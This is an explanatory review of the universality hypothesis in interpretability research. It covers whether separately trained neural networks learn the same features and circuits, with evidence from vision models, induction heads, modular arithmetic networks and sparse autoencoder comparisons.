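# Universality in Interpretability: Do Different Neural Networks Learn the Same Features?

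## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Universality is the conjecture that separately trained neural networks develop analogous features and circuits. The question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal calculations. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave the conjecture its usual wording, as the last of three claims that it called speculative. Earlier researchers had noticed parts of the pattern, and later ones have split the claim into versions, some of which may be true and others false.

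### Neurons, features and circuits

A network that classifies photographs, for example, takes in the colour values of the pixels and outputs a score for each possible label, such as "beagle" or "fire engine". It computes these scores through layers of small calculating units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. This output is the neuron's activation for that photograph. Activations change with each photograph, but the weights are fixed after training. Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them, over many labelled photographs, to improve the scores. A number called the seed determines the starting weights, so two runs that differ only in seed have the same design and data but start from different weights.

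A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge, fur, or the head of a dog. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature. For example, InceptionV1, the Google image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied, has a neuron that responds to dog heads whichever way the dog is facing. More generally, a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, meaning a fixed weighted combination of the layer's neurons. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require that raising or lowering the feature change the behaviour that goes with the concept.

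A circuit is a set of features, together with the weights connecting them, that carries out a computation. InceptionV1 has one for cars, in which a neuron in a middle layer responds to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than having its own neuron.

This is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. An n-dimensional space has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Superposition works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, because later layers can then distinguish which of the two is present. The drawback is that single neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts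 of cars. Superposition also complicates comparisons between networks, since two networks might both represent cars even if none of their neurons match.

### The claim and its forerunners

The third claim of *Zoom In* is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The first two are that features are the basic units of neural networks and that weights connect them into circuits which people can study rigorously. Olah and colleagues deliberately used strong wording because they thought a bold claim was worth stating even if it might prove badly wrong. They modeled their three claims on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

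Part of the claim was already common knowledge. Networks trained on natural photographs nearly always develop first-layer detectors for blobs of colour and Gabor filters, which respond to fine stripes at a particular angle. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) noted in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that when practitioners see anything else, they suspect bad settings or a software bug. The filters appear whether or not the network is trained with labels.

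Yosinski and colleagues tested how far up the network this generality goes. They split the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into two random halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first few layers of one network into a new one, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half of the categories. The first two layers transferred with almost no loss of accuracy, layer three with a small loss, and layers four to seven with a larger one. In layers six and seven, the loss came mainly from features specific to their original task. This shows that early features are useful for a second task, but universality requires a little more, because a second network would have to learn the same features by itself.

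Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, went at that question directly. They trained four networks on ImageNet, all with nearly the design of AlexNet, the classifier that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and each with a different random start. All four labelled just under 59 per cent of the test photographs correctly. To find out whether the same insides lay behind the same scores, the researchers showed two networks the same photographs, took one neuron from each, and computed the correlation between the two sets of activations:

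r = E[(X − μ_X)(Y − μ_Y)] / (σ_X σ_Y)

Here X and Y are the activations of the two neurons, μ is a neuron's average activation, σ is its standard deviation, and E means the average over all the photographs. This activation correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 1 meaning that the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion and values close to 0 meaning that they have little or no linear relationship. Dividing by the standard deviations removes differences of scale, so it does not matter if one network works with larger numbers.

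For each neuron in one network, Li and colleagues looked for the most correlated neuron in the same layer of another. The best-matched pairs had correlations near 1, and the image patches that most strongly activated the two neurons looked alike. The worst-matched neurons had a correlation of only about 0.3 with their closest match. This suggests that some features form reliably, while others form in one network but not in another, or at least not in any single neuron of the other. Agreement was strongest in the first layer and weakest in the fourth.

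When Li and colleagues allowed each neuron only one partner, some pairings became much worse. They suggested this could happen if one network used six neurons to cover the variety of human faces and another used five, leaving one neuron without a match. That fits their broader conclusion that networks share small regions of activation space (subspaces) but not the particular neurons that span them.

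### Why correlation is not enough

Olah and colleagues found this work highly suggestive but did not rest their claim on it, because they worried that two features could be strongly correlated and still differ in important ways, such as a detector for fur texture and a sophisticated detector for dog bodies. Someone who doubts that networks represent anything as meaningful as a dog could accept every correlation in the data without changing their mind.

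A small calculation shows how large the problem can be. Suppose a neuron in one network outputs 1 for photographs of dogs and 0 otherwise, while a neuron in another network outputs 1 for photographs of furry animals and 0 otherwise. Both networks see the same ten photographs, of which five show dogs, one shows a cat and four show things without fur. The dog neuron is active on five photographs, the fur neuron on six, and both are active together on five.

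With outputs of 0 and 1, the top line of the formula reduces to the share of photographs on which both neurons are active, minus the product of the shares on which each is active. That gives 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. The standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.49, so the correlation is 0.2 / 0.245, or about 0.82. For ten other photographs, showing two dogs, six cats and two things without fur, the top line becomes 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04, both standard deviations are 0.4, and the correlation is 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25.

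| Ten photographs | Dog neuron active | Fur neuron active | Both active | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 dogs, 1 cat, 4 without fur | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0.82 |
| 2 dogs, 6 cats, 2 without fur | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |

Both rows show the same neurons, tested on different photographs. If a collection has many dogs and few other furry animals, a fur detector will look like a dog detector. ImageNet is heavily weighted towards dogs, with about a hundred breeds for a network to tell apart. Adding more photographs in the same proportions would not help distinguish the two detectors. The researcher needs photographs that only one of them would respond to, in this case cats, and will know to look for these only after thinking of fur as a rival explanation.

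Using mutual information instead of correlation does not obviously help either. Mutual information picks up relationships that correlation can miss, but when Li and colleagues repeated their matching with it, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. This suggests that correlation was an adequate measure of statistical dependence. But a dog neuron and a fur neuron are statistically dependent in a collection full of dogs, so mutual information could lead to the same wrong match as correlation.

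Low correlation can also mislead. If one network spreads a feature over many neurons through superposition, each of them may correlate only weakly with the neuron that carries the feature in the other network. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features, help with this problem, but researchers who pair those features by correlation can still be misled by high correlations.

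### The test and the stakes

Olah and colleagues described their own evidence as anecdotal. They had seen a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, in several image networks with different architectures, and also in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, instead of ImageNet. They suspected that the claim was true but left open whether these low-level features were typical.

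An ideal test would begin with a thorough account of a feature in one network. Researchers can start by listing the photographs that excite a neuron, then generate an image that excites it as strongly as possible, try it on artificial examples, and read from the weights how earlier features produce it and which later features use it. They can also set the weights by hand to check that their account of the feature reproduces its behaviour. They would then have to find that same feature, and not merely a correlated one, in many other networks. Finally, they would repeat this for features in several successive layers and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each network.

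Looking at the weights can distinguish a dog detector from a fur detector, since presumably only the dog detector would draw on snouts and ears as well as fur. But this takes a lot of work. Olah and colleagues had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and still felt they had not put enough effort into comparing networks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" argues that the kind of circuits research worth doing depends on how far universality holds. It compares the field to cell biology and considers what biologists would do if every species had cells with a completely different set of organelles and proteins. They would probably give up on cells in general and study a few important species. Likewise, if universality mostly failed, researchers would have to study a handful of socially important models, each from scratch, and hope that those models stopped changing every year.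 If it held in its strongest sense, they could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and recognise its entries in model after model. In intermediate cases, some lessons would carry over between models and others would not. In the paper's view, circuits research could survive the outright failure of universality, but not the loss of either of the paper's first two claims, about features and circuits.

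Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue in *A Toy Model of Universality* that what researchers should work on depends on whether universality holds. If it does, they can learn about the large networks in use by studying small ones that they can analyze completely. If it doesn't, effort should shift to automated methods that can handle the large networks directly.

Olah and colleagues also speculate about brains. They would count it as extremely strong evidence for universality if an artificial network revealed an unknown feature and neuroscientists then found it in animals. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis takes this idea much further, proposing that very different learners settle on the same summaries of the world.

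### What two networks might share

The word "analogous" is imprecise. Researchers compare networks on at least four levels, and agreement on one does not guarantee agreement on another.

Two networks share an individual feature if both represent the same thing, such as dog heads, even if they represent it in different places. Shuffling the neurons in a layer and rerouting their weights to match leaves a network's computation unchanged. In parts of a transformer, the design behind current language models, so does rotating the whole activation space, provided the weights rotate with it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) criticizes the original universality claim for lacking an operational specification and uses this fact to define a version of it: networks trained from two random seeds have the same features if some rotation lines their directions up. Activations should then look universal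 after alignment while the raw weights look different, and tools that work on activations should transfer between networks better than tools that work on weights.

**Circuits.** Different networks can compute the same feature in different ways. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways and then merges them. This somewhat surprised Olah and colleagues, because a cruder network could have responded to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. Both networks would have a dog-head neuron, and only the weights would show the difference.

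Networks can share an abstract algorithm but differ in the particular features they use to carry it out. Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of shuffling five objects. Each network turned the elements into matrices and multiplied them, but the family of matrices it used depended on the random seed.

**The overall geometry of a layer.** Researchers can compare two layers without identifying any features by measuring whether both place the same photographs near each other. For instance, they can check whether a beagle lies closer to a wolf than to a fire engine in both layers. They summarize the result as a similarity score, which can be misleading. In the simulations of *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026), two systems that shared only some of their features could score higher than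 two systems with identical features, because the identical pair compressed its features into fewer dimensions.

Much of the disagreement in the literature comes from mixing these levels. *Representational Convergence is not One Thing*, a 2026 essay, attributes most of it to different ideas of what counts as "the same" rather than to disputes over the facts. For example, earlier work had concluded that networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) could learn entirely separate circuits from the same data, which looked like a counterexample to universality. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) then found equivalent geometry and topology in such networks, which made universality plausible again. *What, Where, and How* (2026) reasonably objects that most studies still treat universality as a single yes-or-no question.

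### Weak and strong universality

Chughtai and colleagues divided the claim into strong and weak forms. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that common principles underlie the solutions, but that any given model implements them through somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give nearly the same definitions and specify that, under the weak form, the details may vary with the seed, architecture and training settings. In one respect, both definitions of the strong form are narrower than the claim in *Zoom In*, which also covered features recurring across different tasks.

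Barez and colleagues define weak and strong universality differently. For them, weak universality concerns algorithms and recurring computational patterns, while strong universality means that internal representations converge on a shared form. The same finding can therefore support different forms of the claim. Strong universality as Chughtai and colleagues define it predicts that a feature will recur in many networks, but Barez and colleagues list recurring features and circuits as support for the weak form. They consider the strong form less well supported because its evidence comes mostly from similarity scores that recent studies have found fragile.

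Strong universality, as Chughtai and colleagues define it, is easy to test, because researchers can train one network design from many random seeds and check whether the same features recur. Taken literally, the claim covers all models, so a single exception refutes it, and it is more useful to measure how often a feature recurs. Weak universality can be too easy to satisfy, because any two networks that add correctly share an algorithm if "addition" is a specific enough description. The weak form is meaningful only when researchers specify the algorithm closely enough that a network could have solved the task another way.

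## Features and circuits traced by hand in more than one network

Tracing a mechanism by hand gives a description specific enough to test in a second network. It takes so long that researchers have done it for only a few mechanisms, and they tended to pick ones that looked tractable.

### Curve detectors

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. In InceptionV1, these neurons respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. When a researcher gradually rotates a photograph that excites one of these neurons, that neuron's activation fades and the neuron for the next orientation becomes active.

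Curve detectors get their input mainly from simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers. Each connection is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each position. When the earlier and later neurons prefer the same orientation, the positive weights trace a curve, so the later neuron is most active when short pieces of curve line up along that path. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation from one curve detector to the next.

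"Zoom In" shows curve detectors from four image classifiers, AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. However, it describes the weights only in InceptionV1, so this is stronger evidence for a shared feature than for a shared circuit. People might also have predicted that these networks would learn curve detectors, since photographs are full of curves and neuroscientists had already found curve detectors in animals.

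### High-low frequency detectors

High-low frequency detectors are a less obvious feature, which makes them a better test of universality. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of these neurons in one early layer of InceptionV1. They respond to fine detail (high spatial frequency) on one side of their field of view and smooth or blurry areas (low spatial frequency) on the other. This pattern often occurs where an object in focus meets a blurred background, such as at the edge of a hummingbird's finely feathered head. The neurons can also respond to a change of texture within an object, such as where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen. The next layer uses them mainly to detect the boundaries of objects.

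The researchers noticed that the strongest weights into these detectors came from the same two groups of earlier neurons. To check, they approximated the weights as a sum of two parts:

w(x, y, i) ≈ s₁(x, y) · g₁(i) + s₂(x, y) · g₂(i)

Here w is the weight from earlier neuron i at position (x, y). The non-negative values g give each neuron's share in a group, and s gives the positions where that group excites or inhibits the detector. The procedure always returns two groups when set to find two, so the meaningful result is what each group responds to. One responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, largely regardless of the pattern's angle. Each detector combines the two groups in a different spatial arrangement, with one group exciting it where the other inhibits it.

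The researchers then found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the networks' layers. When they split the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, they again recovered one high-frequency and one low-frequency component. These networks lack the narrow bottleneck that InceptionV1 has between these layers, which helped to rule out the bottleneck as the only reason for InceptionV1's clean result.

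This is stronger evidence than the curve detectors provide, because both the feature and the way it is computed recur. But it comes from only a handful of networks, nearly all of them trained on ImageNet. In a version of AlexNet trained on scenes, the researchers found only some candidate detectors.

### A candidate in the mouse brain

Some neuroscientists had told Olah and colleagues that high-low frequency detectors might be the sort of feature that researchers find in artificial networks before biologists find it in brains. Six years later, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) described neurons in mice that look much like these detectors.

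Researchers showed awake mice 5,100 photographs from ImageNet while recording neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks, the family that includes InceptionV1, to predict each neuron's response to any image. On photographs held back from training, the median noise-adjusted correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice.

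Next, they used the fitted networks to design an image for each neuron that should excite it as much as possible. They then designed 20 more that differed from one another as much as possible but should still produce at least 85 per cent of that response. When they showed these images to the same animals, the varied images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the first image, across 500 neurons from eight mice.

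For many neurons, one part of the field of view contained the same pattern in all the varied images, while the other contained different crops of a single texture. The researchers compared spatial frequencies in the two parts for 1,200 neurons, and 76.5 per cent preferred higher frequencies in the textured part. Simulations of textbook neurons showed almost no such bias. In a further test on the fitted networks, the researchers filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with striped patterns. Of the model neurons, 99.1 per cent responded most strongly to an image with a boundary in it, and 39.2 per cent preferred a boundary where only the frequency changed.

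Ding and colleagues say that this closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks, and suggest that both kinds of visual system may use such a feature to find boundaries. That comes close to what Olah and colleagues said would be extremely strong evidence. But the match is between features, not circuits. The study examined the wiring between neurons to test whether neurons that tolerate more variation receive input from ones that tolerate less, not whether separate high-frequency and low-frequency groups feed the two parts.

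Using a convolutional network to look for a feature known from convolutional networks is also somewhat circular, because the fitted model might favour features that such networks represent easily. Two results reduce this worry. Real neurons in live animals responded to the designed images, and a different model architecture led to similar images. Some of the worry remains because the researchers measured the frequency preference on the designed images themselves. The rediscovery was also not blind, since "Zoom In" thanks one of the study's authors, Sophia Sanborn, for discussing the article's connections to neuroscience.

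### Induction heads

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Two heads in different layers can form an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence.

Suppose the text so far is "violet lamp seven violet". In an earlier layer, the first head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "lamp" also carries the information that "violet" came before it. In a later layer, the second head, called the induction head, attends from the final "violet" to positions that carry this information. It therefore attends to "lamp" and raises its score as the next token. The same two steps work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

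*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers during training and ran more than 50,000 ablations, in which the researchers disabled a head and measured the effect. Models of every size with more than one layer developed induction heads early in training, and at the same time became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. An architectural change that shifted when induction heads could form also shifted when this improvement occurred.

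In small models, disabling induction heads greatly reduced the improvement, which is causal evidence. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. Olsson and colleagues defined these heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens because the weights of large models were too hard to analyze. Their study therefore shows that the same function recurs widely, but not how closely the underlying weights agree.

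More recently, Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, added causal evidence from somewhat larger models. Xu looked for heads that attend to the right token at least 50 times as much as a uniform baseline, then disabled them together. As a control, Xu disabled the same number of random heads in the same layers. In every model tested, from the GPT-2, Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE families, performance depended on a small induction circuit of three to six heads. The evidence is weaker for the three largest models because they got only about 1 to 5 per cent of the test sequences right before any heads were disabled, so there was little performance to lose.

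Xu also trained a small model from six random seeds on text that included a task of recalling a secret code. All six models learned the task, but with different heads. Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, as a neuron's is, so researchers have to match heads by what they do. The use of different heads is therefore not necessarily evidence against universality.

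Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared attention heads across small GPT-style models, training up to 50 copies of each design from different seeds. They matched each head to the one with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The true agreement may be lower than 0.70 suggests, because attention weights are never negative and even unrelated patterns can score fairly high on this measure. Middle layers were the least stable in general, and in deeper layers the unstable heads tended to matter more than their neighbours. Heads were considerably more consistent when the models were trained with a different form of weight decay, which keeps weights small, so how universal heads look depends partly on a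 routine training choice.

Even within one model, the heads in a circuit can change during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined training checkpoints of three models with about a billion active parameters. In each, an induction circuit formed early, but its overlap with the final circuit was only 0.29 to 0.33 (heads in both circuits divided by heads in either). In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads later lost the induction pattern almost completely, while other heads took it up. In OLMo, the overlap was low only because the circuit grew from one head to three, and no heads left it. Xu also found that some heads that no longer passed the screen for induction heads still contributed to induction by detecting repeated tokens, so part of the apparent turnover comes from the screen.

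### The same task in different model families

Induction is simple and useful almost everywhere in text, so it may be unusually likely to recur across networks. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a 2026 study, examined how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. Models of different sizes in Alibaba's Qwen family had very consistent circuits, in which a few attention heads wrote the relevant information. In other families, this information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. The agreement within Qwen might reflect the developer's data and training methods as much as the task.

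Differences between circuits can also mislead. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used an automated method to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, all for copying a repeated sequence. The method returned different circuits for common and rare tokens, and even for repeated runs on equally common tokens. Yet circuits extracted on one kind of token mostly worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions were enough for at least 99 per cent of circuit performance. To check that the method could detect a real difference in function, the researchers applied it to small transformers known to use separate components for two rules, and it correctly found one.

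These comparisons were within single models, so they don't explain away the differences between Qwen and other families. They do show that two circuit diagrams can look different even when the computation is the same. Researchers need to test what the circuits do before treating such a difference as evidence against universality.

### Arithmetic

Small networks trained on arithmetic allow much more complete comparisons. Addition modulo 113 uses only the numbers from 0 to 112, so researchers can check all 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. They also know the mathematics of the task and can compare the weights and activations with it.

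One solution, which Nanda and colleagues found in 2023, places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The network represents each number a by the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. It adds the angles for the two inputs, a and b, and gives each possible answer c a score proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This score is highest when c is the right answer. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer's 1. With k = 40, the same wrong answer scores −0.61. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives the right answer a total of 2 and its neighbour only 0.39, which is why it helps a network to use several frequencies.

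Chughtai and colleagues described a matrix method that generalizes this solution to other groups. The network multiplies the matrices for a and b to get ρ(ab), the matrix for their combination, and scores each candidate c by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The sum is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations.

Chughtai and colleagues tested their theory closely in one network by replacing the relevant neuron activations with the exact matrix entries it predicted, which reduced the network's error by 70 per cent. They then examined networks of two architectures trained on seven groups and found the same method in all of them. The matrix families a network used depended on the seed, though some families were more likely than others. In 50 runs on rearrangements of five objects, most networks used the two most common families, some used others, and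 none used the six-dimensional family. The number of families also varied. The researchers concluded that weak universality held but strong universality did not.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) recounts two challenges that soon arose to even the weak claim. Zhong and colleagues found that some networks use a "pizza" circuit, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles as the clock circuit does. A single network could even contain both circuits. Stander and colleagues then reverse-engineered networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions as before, and concluded that the networks used cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group, rather than multiplying matrices. For example, the numbers modulo 6 split into the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2,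 5}, according to their remainder when divided by 3.

McCracken and colleagues argue that the solutions networks learn for modular addition are all versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem says that a number within a given range can be identified by its remainders when divided by suitable smaller numbers. For example, if the answer to an addition modulo 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. Of these, only 14 leaves remainder 4 when divided by 5, so the two remainders together identify the answer.

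The number 113 is prime, so it has no such exact divisions. But a neuron whose input follows a wave of a given frequency is active on a set of numbers that are nearly equivalent for that frequency, which the researchers call an approximate coset. Adding up neurons with different frequencies singles out the one answer that is in all their sets. The researchers prove that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough. By their formula, four random frequencies for modulus 113 have at least a 50% chance of scoring the right answer at least 0.4 above every wrong one, where the maximum score is 4. Nanda and colleagues had found three to eight frequencies in trained networks.

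The researchers tested this account in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler ones without attention, with one to four layers. First-layer neurons almost always fitted simple waves, and the simpler networks stayed fully accurate when the researchers replaced the neurons in every layer with fitted waves. Deeper layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable input representation used every available frequency instead of a small number, and the researchers do not know why adding a layer changes this. The extension to all groups remains a conjecture because they did not study groups between modular addition and rearrangements.

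Whether these networks learn "the same thing" therefore depends on the level of description:

| What researchers compare in modular addition | Do the networks agree? |
|---|---|
| The particular frequencies | No, they vary with the seed |
| How the network combines the two inputs | Not always: there are clock and pizza circuits |
| The form of first-layer neurons | Almost always simple waves |
| The abstract algorithm | Yes, in the architectures tested |

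The 2025 result is compatible with the 2023 one because networks can use the same algorithm with different frequencies. A researcher who understands the algorithm knows what to look for in a new network, but still has to find out which frequencies that network uses. A tool that removes one frequency might work on one network and do nothing to another trained the same way.

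## Automated comparison of neurons and sparse autoencoder features

Researchers have written programs that take every neuron or feature in one network, find its closest counterpart in another, and count the good matches. These programs compare thousands of features, more than researchers could check by hand, including ones nobody would have thought to look for. But most matches are based on activation correlation, which can pair a dog detector with a fur detector.

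### Few neurons recur

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. They kept the design and training data the same to make matches as likely as possible. They ran 100 million tokens of text through the models and, for each neuron in one model, found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four.

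With about 98,000 candidates in each copy, some neuron will correlate fairly well by luck. The researchers therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of each layer's neurons, and subtracted the best correlation they found from the original one. The mixtures carry the same information as the neurons, so a neuron keeps a high score only if it resembles a particular neuron in the other copy. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5 across the four other copies. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) met this threshold, compared with 4.2 per cent in the small version.

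The neurons that passed usually had a clear meaning. For example, one is active when the previous token contains a comma, and another is active in medical text. A neuron with a good match in one copy generally had a good match in all of them.

The low count of shared neurons doesn't necessarily mean that few features are shared, because a neuron-by-neuron search can miss shared features that are in superposition. To compare features, researchers first have to extract them from the neurons' activations.

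### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. Let x be the list of that layer's activations for one token. The SAE rewrites x as a sum of a few directions from a long list, its dictionary:

x ≈ x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_m(x)d_m

Each d is a direction of length 1 that stands for one feature, f(x) is that feature's activation, and b is a fixed offset. The number of features, m, is usually several times the number of neurons. The SAE computes each feature's activation from x much as a neuron would, with weights w and a constant c:

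f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · (x − b) + c_i)

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + α(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_m(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total activation, with weight α. Without the penalty, there would be infinitely many ways to write the same x, because the dictionary has more directions than the layer has neurons.

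Suppose a layer has two neurons and a car makes both output 3. An SAE could reconstruct this exactly using one direction per neuron, each with an activation of 3, for a total of 6. It could also do so using a single "car" direction halfway between the two, with an activation of about 4.2 and therefore a lower penalty. Many newer SAEs, known as TopK SAEs, have no penalty and instead keep only the k largest activations for each token.

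### Features in separately trained models

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) compared two small language models, each with a single layer of 512 neurons, that differed only in their random seeds. They trained an SAE with 4,096 features on each. The median correlation between a feature and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

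They also checked whether matched features affect the next-token prediction in the same way. In one pair, both features respond to an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE, and their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the prediction were negatively correlated across the whole vocabulary. Both strongly raise the probability of the full stop that follows the abbreviation, and their effects differ only on tokens that matter little there. When the researchers counted effects only on the tokens that actually came next, features that were active together generally also helped to predict the same tokens. This partly answers the worry about correlation, at least for one-layer models, because the matched features have similar effects as well as similar activations.

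*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared features across architectures, using Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads and instead carries a running summary of the text, its state, from token to token. Both models were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, the procedure that splits text into tokens. The researchers trained SAEs with 24,576 features on every layer of both models, then looked for each Pythia feature's best match anywhere in Mamba. For comparison, they repeated the search in a second Pythia with a different seed, and in a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

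| Where the researchers looked for the best match | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| A Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| SAEs with random weights | Below about 0.2 |

Changing only the SAE lowers the average score by about 0.19 from a perfect 1, the largest of the three drops. Changing the language model's seed as well lowers it by another 0.08, and changing the architecture lowers it by a further 0.04. Over 60 per cent of Pythia's features matched almost equally well in Mamba and in the second Pythia.

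Most correlations near 1 were between simple features, such as those for a single token. Pairs that shared a more abstract theme often scored between 0.3 and 0.8, because each feature responded more strongly to different examples of it. Wang and colleagues therefore could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture.

The researchers also traced how Mamba continues a repeated sequence such as "violet lamp seven violet". They swapped in activations from altered texts, one path at a time, and found that Mamba combines "violet" and "lamp" at the position of "seven", one token later than a transformer's induction circuit does. Mamba writes the pair into its state at layer 17 and uses it to predict "lamp" when "violet" appears again. The researchers do not know why the delay occurs. Mamba lacks the attention heads that the transformer's circuit uses, so finding a similar mechanism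 there is better evidence for a shared algorithm than finding one in another transformer would be, although the evidence covers only one simple task.

Two models might also arrange their features the same way relative to each other but use different directions for them. For instance, the features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" might be close together in both models. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tested this by pairing SAE features across models by activation correlation, then comparing the paired directions using two scores that ignore rotation.

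Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first drops the dimensions along which each model's directions vary little. It then finds weighted combinations of the remaining dimensions that correlate across the paired features, and averages their correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every two features in one model and between their partners in the other, then measures how similar the rank order of the distances is in the two models. RSA is stricter in one respect, because SVCCA can stretch one space to fit the other, and stretching changes the distances that RSA compares.

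Lan and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder features from middle layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The similarity scores were 0.70 by SVCCA and 0.195 by RSA, compared with 0.009 and 0.0004 when features were paired at random. The arrangements of features in the two models are clearly related, but the distances between features agree only loosely.

However, these scores cover only a selected minority of features. The researchers discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding. They also required both features to share a keyword among their five strongest tokens, and allowed each feature only one partner. These filters left about 10 to 30 per cent of pairs. Because the keyword rule tends to keep pairs that already look alike, the high scores are weak evidence about the other 70 to 90 per cent. The models in each comparison also shared a tokenizer, because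 the method requires activations on identical tokens. The main comparisons were all between models from the same developer, which makes agreement more likely.

### Two dictionaries for the same model

All these studies assume that an SAE's dictionary fairly represents the model's features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this assumption by training SAEs that differed only in their random seed, using the same model and the same data in the same order.

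Because both dictionaries describe the same model, Paulo and Belrose could compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. This comparison would be misleading for separately trained models, because their activation spaces may be rotated relative to each other. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports that a single rotation, fitted to one batch of activations, was enough to transfer an SAE's dictionary from one small transformer to another.

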